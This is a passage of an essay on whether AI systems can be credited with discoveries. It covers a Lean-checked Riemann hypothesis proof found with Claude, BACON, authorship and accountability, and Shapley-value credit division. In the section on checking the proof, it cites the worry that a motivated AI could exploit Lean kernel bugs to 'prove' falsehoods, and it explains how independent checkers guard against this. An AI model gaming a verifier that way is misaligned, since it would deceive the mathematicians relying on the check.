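It is less obvious which AI he means. Anthropic made the model and PSI made the system that ran it, so crediting the model alone would leave out much of what found the proof. The whole running system is the best candidate for the discoverer, just as people credit a mathematician rather than her memory. The published facts also come mainly from PSI, which has a commercial interest in reporting that humans gave little guidance. Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but it can't show whether anyone at PSI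 helped with it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a million, about one number in fourteen is prime. Mathematicians have known since 1896 roughly how many primes to expect up to any given point. The Riemann hypothesis says that the true count always stays close to the expected one. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the simplest version, in which the error in counting the primes up to n is about the square root of n, apart from slowly growing factors. The error would be about the same size if chance determined whether each number was prime.

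On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. No ordinary paper accompanied it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The main evidence about who did what is Alpöge's own statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov for a version of the problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov counted how many times over an expression equals zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a much simpler setting, and guided the work to the right full-scale version of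 that setting. This led Alpöge and Claude to examine chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

Claude then suggested using a chain of √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand steps. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and he says Claude made tens of comparable ones. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

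His timeline of the advances that led to the proof begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Claude's proof may therefore build on work by a rival company's AI as well as by human mathematicians. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

### Checking 17 million lines

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers took about a day to check a proof that was too long for anyone to check by reading.

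The formal statement had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, where experts had vetted it before the proof existed. The code also had to compile, and dozens of people ran it and got the same file. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was the one in Mathlib and not a subtly easier one.

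Finally, the volunteers had to rule out a fault in Lean itself. Aaronson had pointed out that past bugs in the kernel allowed people to prove that 0 equals 1, and that an AI system with enough motivation could probably exploit such a bug. So the volunteers ran the proof through several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming standard set theory. Every checker accepted the proof, and the communities certified it as correct.

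The checks relied on more human work, including years of building Mathlib. But a referee who confirms a proof doesn't become its discoverer, and neither do the people who write checking software.

### Who discovered the proof?

Duede and Friedman's account fits this case easily, because few gaps in mathematics were better known. But it leaves open whether Claude bridged the gap alone or together with Alpöge. The decisive-contribution test doesn't settle this either, because Alpöge's choice of approach and Claude's chain of √X steps both look like steps that others had failed to take. Joint credit is the natural answer, and Alpöge himself describes the work that way.

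Quanta Magazine observed that the result, unlike other recent ones by AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Torres draws the same contrast, noting that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, while most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Alpöge's testimony deserves some caution. Scientists usually have reason to exaggerate their own part in a result, and Alpöge, who works for Claude's maker, Anthropic, also has reason to exaggerate Claude's. Records of the sessions would be better evidence than his memory of them.

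The case is also a problem for the view that discovery requires understanding. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. If a discoverer must fully understand the finding, perhaps nobody has yet discovered this proof, even though everyone can know that it is correct. It seems better to say that Alpöge and Claude have discovered the proof and that understanding it is a further achievement, which Aaronson expects to take human mathematicians years.

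That further achievement may matter more to mathematics. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so its truth surprised nobody. He quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Whoever finds the new idea inside the 17 million lines and explains it will also have a good claim to a discovery.

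Alessandro Maria Masullo had meanwhile been writing his own proof without AI, a 940-page draft that he says is far from ready. If a corrected version works, it would show that people could have settled the question without Claude, but it would not rule out that Claude had a part in settling it first.

### Can a program that learns from examples find something new?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2026 that generative AI trained by supervised learning cannot make novel discoveries. In supervised learning, a program is trained on examples with known answers, as AlphaFold was. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts itself according to how well they worked.

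A program trained only to match known answers can still produce new ones. A program that has learned addition from examples can add two numbers that nobody has added before. Producing something new is fairly easy compared with finding out whether it is any good. That requires some kind of test, and supervised learning doesn't provide one for questions whose answers nobody knows.

The systems behind the recent discoveries do have tests. PSI's system had Lean, and FunSearch had a scoring program. FunSearch is the more revealing case for Sutton's claim, because the scores were not used to retrain its language model. Earlier high-scoring rules were only included in its prompts. A defender of Sutton could say that the discovery came from the trial and error and the language model only supplied guesses. That may be true, but the trial and error was part of the AI system. The argument would then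 show that a language model can't discover anything on its own, which is compatible with the view that the whole AI system can.

The two proofs are strong evidence against the broad claim that generative AI cannot produce new knowledge. They are weaker evidence against Sutton's narrower claim about supervised learning. Developers now usually also train language models with reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. If that extra training made the proofs possible, Sutton could be right about supervised learning, and these systems could still have made discoveries themselves.

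### Making a finding and deserving praise

Whether an AI system made a new finding is a separate question from whether it deserves praise. People can answer the first by checking whether the finding was new and correct, and which steps the system took. The second also depends on what praise is for and what kind of thing can deserve it.

For humans, too, making a discovery is different from deserving praise for it. A doctor who learns something by experimenting on patients without their consent has made a finding but deserves no praise for it. A mathematician who spends ten years failing to prove a theorem may deserve a good deal of praise, especially if others later use her methods.

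Duede and Friedman rely on this separation when they say that AI systems can be discoverers without being candidates for prizes. But they also write that scientists who make discoveries deserve credit and praise because they have successfully dealt with an epistemic gap. If that success is what earns a scientist praise, an AI system that does the same should earn it too. To avoid this conclusion, Duede and Friedman would have to add another condition for praise, such as effort, responsibility or the ability to care about the result. Any of these could be reasonable, but each would need its own defence.

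Their discussion of the abilities they rejected may contain part of their answer. They think that when scientists show competence and insight, other people learn whom to trust and where to send money and students. Praise can also guide some of these decisions. For example, praising Bell Burnell gives a university a reason to hire her. Praising a model may help a laboratory choose which one to use, but it cannot encourage the model to take up a neglected problem or compensate it for years of work.

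The reactions to the Riemann proof show how easily people confuse the two claims. Alpöge wrote that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled". The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge on his achievement and did not mention Claude. These reactions are compatible if Alpöge was praising the quality of the work and the communities were recognising a colleague. People can accept that Claude found much of the proof without thinking that they owe it anything, in the same way that they can admire a brilliant move by a chess program.

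## The case that AI is an instrument and only people discover

On the instrument view, Claude did not discover any part of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge discovered it with Claude, as a biologist might discover a bacterium with a microscope. People who hold this view rely on three arguments:

1. An instrument extends what its user can do, so the user makes any discovery that comes from it.
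2. A discoverer must have aims and must grasp what the finding is.
3. Credit belongs only to those who can answer for the work.

The accountability argument is about who should get credit, so it could be sound even if an AI system had made the discovery. The arguments from instruments and from understanding are meant to show that the AI system did not make the discovery.

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, wrote that machines matter to science as tools for the people who pose hypotheses, design experiments and make sense of the results. He also announced that his journals would not accept an AI program as an author, and noted that authors must be accountable for their research. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* places Thorp at one end of the debate over authorship. At the other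 end are Jenkins and Lin, who argued that an AI system could be an author if it contributed enough.

Thorp was writing about a chatbot that sometimes cited studies that did not exist, and few people would have credited it with a discovery. By 2026, AI agents were proposing hypotheses and choosing what to investigate, so the instrument view now needs a better defence than a description of how people and AI usually divide the work.

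### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that if Lovelace meant a machine never does anything really new, the same might be true of people, whose original work may have grown from what their teachers taught them. If she meant that a machine can never surprise anyone, he disagreed, because machines often surprised him. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them.

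Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since a telescope can surprise an astronomer too. Turing made a better point later in the paper, when he suggested building machines that learn, whose teachers would often not know what was going on inside them. This applies well to language models, whose developers write the training procedure but not the settings it produces. Nobody knew how to order a computer to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, because nobody knew how to prove it.

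Lovelace's description still fits a program whose authors wrote all its rules by hand. The best-known programs of this kind presented as discoverers were the BACON programs.

### How BACON found Kepler's third law

Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues wrote several versions of BACON, starting in the late 1970s. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) explain in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that they were testing whether creative thinking uses the same processes as ordinary problem solving. If so, a program with those processes should be able to find famous laws from the data their discoverers had.

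One of its first tasks was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to its period, the time it takes to go round once. The cube of the distance divided by the square of the period is the same for every planet. The program had no information about astronomy or gravity. It followed a few general rules:

- If a quantity is the same in every row of the table, report it as a law.
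- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one quantity rises while another falls, multiply them.
- Treat each new quantity like the original measurements, and repeat.

The simplest version, BACON.1, worked on three invented planets.

| Planet | Distance (D) | Period (P) | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

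Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program divides one by the other to get D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these to get D³/P², which is 1 for every planet.

Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that a later version using the same approach also found forms of Ohm's law for electric circuits, Coulomb's law for electric charges and the ideal gas law. Another version worked on the temperature that two liquids reach when mixed, and had to assign a new number to each substance to make the data fit. Chemists call this number specific heat. Bradshaw and his co-authors had debugged early versions of BACON on Kepler's law and Ohm's law, but had not designed it with specific heat in mind.

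### Who chose the columns?

BACON started with a table for which somebody had already chosen distance and period as the relevant quantities. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticised programs of this kind in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* for starting from data that people had already organised. Battleday and Gershman (2024) restate the complaint in *Artificial intelligence for science*, that the modellers used hindsight to include only the relevant data and to arrange them so that simple rules would find the answer.

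Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* compares BACON's data with the historical record. BACON's developers admitted that they had made up the numbers for the three planets to fit Kepler's law exactly. BACON.3 used realistic distances for six planets, all within about 0.3 per cent of Kepler's figures. But it also used a table of the planets' angles around the sun, and Heeffer found nothing like this in the book where Kepler announced the law.

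Kepler had the necessary data for 17 years before he found the law in 1618. He was looking for musical and geometrical proportions in the solar system because he believed God had used them to design it. Heeffer thinks Kepler started from a proportion and tested it against the data, while BACON started from the data. That is plausible, but Kepler never explained how the idea came to him.

Heeffer has stronger evidence on the sine law, which describes how light bends when it passes from air into water. The law relates the sines of two angles, and BACON's developers told the program to look at sines instead of angles. For centuries, the main data came from tables by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. Heeffer shows that Ptolemy's figures fit a simple quadratic formula perfectly, probably because someone had adjusted them to change in regular steps. A program looking for the best curve through these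 figures would have found the wrong law.

Another of Heeffer's objections, that a quadratic formula also fits the three invented planets, is less convincing. A quadratic can be fitted to any three planets at different distances, and a fourth planet would quickly show which law was right. At a distance of 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and Heeffer's formula gives 69.

*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) describes an experiment in which 14 people also tried the task with a prepared table of the planetary data, without being told what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close. Preparing the table turned a problem that Kepler had failed to solve for years into one that several people could solve in a laboratory, though the remaining work was evidently not trivial, since most of the participants failed.

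Battleday and Gershman call solving a specified problem the "easy problem" of science and coming up with it the "hard problem". Another of their examples is STAHLp, a program that worked out oxygen's role from two statements about mercury and its oxide. Its designers had chosen them from a confusing mass of observations. They had also allowed gases to be ingredients of other substances, and told the program to reject any reaction in which something vanished. Many chemists in the 1770s accepted neither assumption, and Lavoisier's achievement was largely to introduce them.

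The hindsight complaint is a good reason not to credit BACON or STAHLp with what Kepler and Lavoisier did. Neither program made a discovery in any case, because scientists already knew the results.

### When the system chooses what to examine

The agents that found ART, the enzyme system with the repeat array, read raw DNA, and no one had given them a column labelled "repeats". Anthropic's scientists had chosen the enzyme family, but unless Mestre's unpublished work somehow reached the model, they could not have used hindsight to prepare the data, because they did not know about the array.

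Other recent systems are closer to BACON. The 2025 blog post *AI discovers "X"* discusses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that found a faster way to multiply certain grids of numbers. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to present them to the program. The post compares this with the proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with hundreds of hours of computing. They broke the problem into cases that a computer could check, so it makes sense to call them the discoverers of the proof and the computer their instrument.

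The analogy with a microscope works best when people choose what to look at and interpret what they see. A biologist puts a slide under the lens, looks at the image and decides that something in it is odd. In the ART search, agents did all three. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* similarly argues that telescopes and microscopes do narrow, well-defined jobs, while language models can take on open-ended intellectual work, which makes it harder to tell the tool from its user.

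A supporter of the instrument view could reply that selection is just another job for an instrument, as when a thermostat "chooses" when to turn on the heating. But Anthropic's scientists, unlike someone setting a thermostat, left the agents to judge what would count as interesting. The analogy therefore gets weaker as people leave more of these decisions to the system, and it fits a predictor like AlphaFold better than it fits an agent.

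People still posed the broad problem in all these cases, and Battleday and Gershman would say that this was the hard part. That is a good reason to give those people credit, but it doesn't rule out a discovery by anyone else, since a mathematician who proves another person's conjecture has still discovered the proof.

### Aims and understanding

BACON had an aim only in the sense that its programmers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant. The ART agents also got their aim from people, through a prompt. But Jocelyn Bell Burnell discovered pulsars while working on a project that her supervisor had designed to find quasars. If discoverers must choose the aim of their research, many doctoral students would not count as discoverers either.

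A weaker requirement is that a discoverer must pursue an aim and adjust to what turns up, which AI agents can do. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, reject the idea of AI scientists but accept that these systems can act to achieve goals.

Understanding is harder to assess because people mean different things by it. In a practical sense, someone who understands a finding can explain it, answer questions about it and see where else it applies. Examiners can test a model for these abilities much as they test a student. The agent that found ART compared it with known enzyme families and described what was unusual about it, which is some evidence of practical understanding.

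In a stronger sense, understanding requires a conscious experience of grasping something. Resnik and colleagues call consciousness one of the universe's greatest mysteries, and there is no agreed test for whether a language model has it. If the instrument view depends on this sense of understanding, it may be right, but nobody can currently show that it is.

Resnik and colleagues also cite research suggesting that language models match patterns and predict words instead of reasoning soundly. A month after their paper came out, Physical Superintelligence announced that its system had produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. If pattern matching is enough to produce such a proof, then showing that a system works by pattern matching does not show that it can't discover things.

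### Neither authors nor scientists

Resnik and colleagues mainly defend the accountability argument. In a paper published in *Frontiers in Genetics* in October 2026, they consider agents that can plan a study, carry it out and write it up with little supervision. They distinguish causal agency, the ability to make things happen, from moral agency, the ability to act on moral choices. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop causes the damage but is not morally responsible for it. The parent may be, because the parent had a duty to supervise the child.

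Resnik and colleagues argue that AI agents have causal agency but not moral agency, because they do not understand moral duties and have no inner motivation to fulfil them. They see too little evidence that present systems have what moral agency would require, such as consciousness, a personal history, and emotions like guilt and shame. They accept that the matter is controversial, that some philosophers require less, and that future systems might meet their own standard.

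They conclude that an AI agent should not be an author, because an author has to consent to publication and take responsibility if the data turn out to be wrong. They also reject the word "scientist" for these systems. In their view, science is a community whose members share values such as honesty and agree to live by them, and only moral agents can do that.

These conclusions about authorship and membership of a profession are reasonable, but they do not show that only people discover things. The child in the gift shop broke the plate, even though the child is not responsible for it. A scientist who dies before publishing still made her discovery, even though she can't answer questions about her work. Resnik and colleagues themselves want scientists to disclose what an agent did, partly so that readers can attribute the work properly.

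Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, describes authorship as less about writing a paper than about authorising it as a fair account of the evidence. Someone can authorise a paper in this sense even if somebody else found the result.

The distinction also matters for what Resnik and colleagues call the "no eligible authors" problem. If an agent does nearly all the work, perhaps no person has done enough to be an author. They reply that people should be more involved from the start, or at least add something useful later, such as auditing the data or repeating an experiment. The paper would then have an author who could answer for it, but that person would not be the discoverer, just as a referee is not.

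Resnik and colleagues' advice also fits awkwardly with their comparison of AI agents to ordinary laboratory tools. They tell scientists to treat an agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, who will make mistakes and need critical feedback. They mean this to keep people alert, not as a claim about what agents are. Still, scientists don't need to treat a microscope this way, because it does not draw conclusions that could be wrong.

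### Can praise mean anything to a machine?

Resnik and colleagues compare AI agents to a car's fuel pump. A mechanic may say that a faulty pump was "responsible" for a loss of power, but it makes no sense to blame the pump, or to praise one that works. The sensible response to a broken pump is to repair or replace it.

Praise isn't meaningless for a system just because the system doesn't seek it, since some people don't seek it either. But a shy mathematician can know that others have recognised her work and may mind if they credit someone else, whereas there is no good evidence that a language model minds who gets the credit.

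People can meaningfully praise what an AI system does. Someone who calls a step in a proof ingenious is judging the step, and the judgement can be true whoever or whatever produced the step. They are also saying more than that the system is reliable, which is about the most anyone can say for a fuel pump. Thanks and prizes are different because they are meant to give recipients what they are owed, and it is hard to see how anyone could owe something to a system that has no interests.

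A newspaper headline or a medal would not have the same effect on a model as the kind of reward developers use in training, where they score its answers and adjust it to produce more of the good ones.

### Less credit for success, the same blame for failure

If an AI system is only an instrument, its user should presumably get the credit for what it produces. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that users often deserve less credit than this, but just as much blame when things go wrong. Earning credit for a good result usually takes effort, talent or sacrifice, while carelessness is enough to deserve blame for a bad one. Someone who publishes a model's output after a quick glance has shown little skill, but has been careless enough to deserve blame if the output turns out to be harmful.

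AI could help produce something valuable that no person can claim as an achievement, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues call an achievement gap. The instrument view has trouble with such cases because, if the machine cannot deserve credit and its user has not earned much, some of the credit goes to nobody. The distributed-credit view could give it to people who contributed earlier, such as those who produced the training data.

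Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public judges users this way. They analysed answers from 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each person read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. In different versions, Robin wrote the post without AI, used a standard language model, or used a model trained further on Robin's own writing. The post then turned out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

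The table shows how average ratings changed when Robin used a standard model instead of writing the post without AI. Because of a programming error, Singapore had no usable results for this comparison.

| Country | Change in credit | Change in blame |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not statistically significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not statistically significant) |

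Using AI reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but did not clearly reduce the blame in any of them. When the model had learned from Robin's own writing, however, Robin got about as much credit as for writing the post unaided. Participants seem to have counted Robin's earlier work, even though Robin had done little for this post.

The experiment was about a careless blogger, so its results may not apply to a scientist who spent months guiding an agent. Participants also rated only Robin, so the results don't show that they gave the AI system the credit Robin lost. They may have thought that Robin had not worked very hard.

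In science, there is a strong case for keeping the blame with users. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a warning that heavy use of agents could leave nobody clearly responsible when errors cause harm. To prevent this, Resnik and colleagues want to hold scientists responsible if an agent invents data, and they consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output.

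Scientists might reasonably complain that they would then bear all the risk of using an agent and get only part of the credit. Bell Burnell's argument about supervisors would support giving them more credit. But a supervisor who did little can accept responsibility for a result without having discovered it. It would be fairer to give scientists credit for checking the agent's work, since that takes skill and effort and they would be blamed for neglecting it.

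## Whether contributions can be measured and credit divided

The distributed-credit view holds that credit should follow contribution. Applying it means comparing, for example, the contribution of a scientist who checked an agent's work with those of the agent and the people who built the database it searched. Several methods can put a number on each contribution. They give exact answers once someone has listed the contributors and worked out what would have happened without them. Both steps are difficult in real research, and a small change to the list can change the answer a lot.

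### One database and one agent

Suppose an agent finds a new enzyme by searching a database of DNA sequences, and nobody could have found it without both the database and the agent.

The simplest measure is the but-for test, which counts a contribution if the finding would not have happened without it. The database and the agent both pass. The test doesn't work when contributions can replace each other. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern imagine a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Changing one vote would not change the result, so by this test no voter helped the candidate win. AlphaFold's two large sequence collections could replace each other in the same way.

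The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, deals with this problem. Imagine that the contributors join a project one at a time, and note how much each adds on arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining. In symbols, it is the average of v(S plus the contributor) − v(S), where S is the group that has already arrived and v(S) is what that group could achieve alone. Shapley's is the only rule with all of these properties:

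- The shares add up to the whole value.
- Interchangeable contributors get equal shares.
- Anyone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- The shares from two separate projects can simply be added together.

AlphaFold lost 6.1 points of accuracy without its two sequence collections. Each collection contributes more than five of those points if it is added first and less than one if it is added second, so averaging the two orders gives each about three. In the enzyme example, let the value be 1 if someone finds the enzyme and 0 otherwise. The finding requires both the database and the agent, so whichever is added second contributes the full 1, and each averages 1/2.

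Chockler and Halpern propose a different measure, the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the contribution decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes would already be decisive, so each of those voters would have a degree of 1. The database and the agent also have a degree of 1 each. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares, and Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

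### How the list of contributors changes the shares

The table shows what happens to the enzyme example as its details change.

| Contributors | Who passes the but-for test | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database and agent, both indispensable | Both | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Nine indispensable laboratories and the agent | All ten | 1/10 each | 1 each |
| Database, agent, and a human who could have replaced the agent | Database only | Database 2/3, agent 1/6, human 1/6 | Database 1, agent 1/2 or 1, human 0 |
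| Agent and 10,000 depositors, of whom any 1,000 could be missing | Agent only | Agent about 10%, each depositor about 0.009% | Agent 1, each depositor 1/1001 |

In the second row, the sequences come from nine laboratories, and the search would have failed if any one laboratory's sequences had been missing. The agent's share falls from 1/2 to 1/10, although its work is the same. The agent's maker could reverse this by counting the database as one contributor and dividing the agent into nine indispensable parts, such as the model, the harness and the search software. Neither grouping is obviously right.

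The third row adds a human expert who could have done the agent's search but never did. In each of the six possible orders of arrival, the finding becomes possible once the database and either searcher have arrived. The database arrives second or third in four of the orders and gets the credit for making the finding possible. In the other two it arrives first, and whichever searcher arrives second gets the credit. The human therefore receives as much credit as the agent, despite having done none of the searching.

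Listing only the participants would avoid crediting the idle human, but it would return the agent's share to 1/2, and the calculation would no longer reflect how easily someone could have replaced the agent. Chockler and Halpern's measure also avoids crediting the idle human. It gives the agent either 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the calculation is allowed to include the unlikely case in which the human was available but failed to find the enzyme.

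A human who ran the same search and finished a day later has a better claim. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Chockler and Halpern give Billy no responsibility for breaking it. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, disagree, comparing the pair to two assassins who shoot someone at the same moment without knowing about each other. Most people would hold both assassins responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. Under the priority convention, the slower scientist gets no credit, like Billy. But in practice, at least in structural biology, scientists who lose such races still get a good share of the citations.

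The last row is the closest to a real database, which usually holds more than any one search needs. If the finding could still be made without any 1,000 of the depositors, but not without 1,001, a depositor becomes decisive only when 1,000 others are missing, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/1001. The Shapley value gives the depositors about 90 per cent of the credit as a group but very little individually, which illustrates the objection that widely shared credit rewards nobody.

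People can also exploit the rules by registering duplicates. If two laboratories hold the same data and only one copy is needed, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one laboratory registers a second copy under another name, there are three interchangeable contributors, and that laboratory receives 2/3. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a contributor can never lose by doing this when contributions overlap in such a way that each newcomer adds less as the group grows. Anyone who can run an AI agent can run many copies of it, so a credit system that counted agents separately would be easy to cheat.

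People with rival views about AI also disagree about who belongs on the list. Baier and colleagues assign responsibility only to those who can plan and act intentionally, which excludes a database and, on the instrument view, the agent too. The agent's 1/2 might then go to the scientist who ran it. Or the agent might count as background, like the electricity supply, and the people who built the database would get all the credit. Someone who thinks AI systems can be discoverers would leave the 1/2 with the agent. The Shapley value cannot settle this dispute, because calculating it requires an agreed list.

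### Claude's protein binders

Scientists can sometimes measure what a contribution added by comparing results with and without it. A protein-design campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2026 shows how much such a comparison requires. The task was to design binders, small proteins that stick tightly to a chosen target protein. Designing a binder is an early step in developing some drugs, since many medicines work by binding to a target.

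*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a campaign in which two versions of Claude designed binders for 16 targets. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs without knowing which model had produced each one. One target clumped together during the tests and gave no usable results. Across the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs bound (27 per cent), and 14 of those targets had at least one successful design. The tests measured only binding, not whether the proteins would do anything useful in the body.

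The hit rate depended on the model and the setup, but much more on the target. When each model worked on all its targets in one 48-hour session, Claude Opus 4.8 had a hit rate of 22.6 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 26.7 per cent. Mythos Preview reached 35.1 per cent when it worked on one target at a time for 24 hours. For the receptor TREM2, 72 of 90 designs bound, while none of the 90 designs for the bacterial protein MBP did.

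People and existing software had supplied a great deal. Anthropic's staff chose the targets and wrote a protocol of about 16,000 words. About a third was scientific guidance, and the rest was operating instructions on matters such as managing time, computing budgets and teams of agents. The staff revised the operating instructions over several test campaigns until Claude could reliably work for a day or two. The protocol required Claude to use seven specific programs for generating protein shapes and to score its candidates with a formula that the team had tested on 3,532 designs from earlier research. Other researchers had written all the design programs and made them freely available. One of these, SolubleMPNN, produced the amino-acid sequences of 1,133 of the 1,315 designs whose origins were recorded in detail.

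Claude made the decisions that were specific to each target. It read about the protein, chose which part of its surface to aim at, installed and ran the programs, improved the most promising candidates and ranked the final 30. Nobody at Anthropic changed its choices before ordering the proteins.

### Was Claude better than human designers?

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares these results with a typical hit rate of 10 to 15 per cent. That figure comes from the overall results on Proteinbase, a public collection of designs by many groups for many targets, so it is only a rough guide. Open competitions are a better comparison because Adaptyv, one of the laboratories that tested Claude's designs, had also tested the entries. The table gives the share of designs that bound.

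| Target | Claude | Competition entries |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

The differences for EGFR and 15-PGDH are small enough to be due to chance. For RBX1, Adaptyv also measured Claude's best design alongside the competition winner, and Claude's bound more than ten times as tightly. For the Nipah virus protein, Claude's designs bound about twice as often as the competition entries, but the best entry bound more tightly than any of Claude's. Who did better on Nipah depends on whether success means more binders or a stronger one, and someone would have to choose between these measures before calculating Shapley values.

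Adaptyv concluded that Claude seems to have matched or surpassed expert designers at operating openly available tools. Anthropic announced that Claude designs binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". But Shanehsazzadeh says the team did not run a matching campaign with human experts and does not claim Claude would beat an expert with the same tools and budget.

The more careful statement is right because the competition entrants included beginners as well as experts, and some of the TREM2 teams were AI agents. Entrants also had different budgets, and some may have used older programs. Claude's reading list included the results of four of the six competitions. AlphaFold's lead over its rivals was better evidence of what its makers had added, since every rival had the same archive of structures.

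Calculating Claude's Shapley value would require the result for every combination of contributors. Four contributors (Claude, the protocol, the design programs and the computing budget) make 16 combinations, and the campaign measured only the one that included all four. It would be especially useful to know how human experts or an ordinary script would do with the same protocol, programs and budget, and how Claude would do without the protocol.

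Even comparisons within the campaign are hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, but it also had 2.8 times as much computing per target. Only Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, after several earlier design efforts had failed. That may have been luck, since each campaign ran only once and used a different mix of programs.

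Some evidence suggests that parts of Claude's work were replaceable. Another group's automated workflow used one of the same design programs to make ten binders for TREM2, and nine worked. Of the top ten designs from each of Claude's three TREM2 campaigns, ten, nine and ten worked. Claude's final ranking also did no better than the scoring formula it was mostly based on. On a scale where 1 means that every working design ranked above every failure, a random order would score 0.35, Claude's ranking scored 0.48 and the formula alone scored 0.52. Claude may still have contributed a lot earlier, by choosing where to aim and which candidates to improve, but the campaign did not test those choices separately.

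Luebbert came closer to isolating a contribution by testing the same agents with and without her team's retrieval program, gget virus. The program helped the strongest agent much less than the weakest, and its benefit may shrink further as models improve. If credit depended only on how much a tool helped, the people who wrote the program would then deserve less credit over time for the same work.

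### Estimating the influence of training data

It is even harder to measure the contributions of people whose writing a language model learned from. The but-for test applies to them in principle, but retraining a large model without each document in turn would be far too expensive. Researchers therefore estimate how the model would change if a document were removed, an approach they call data attribution.

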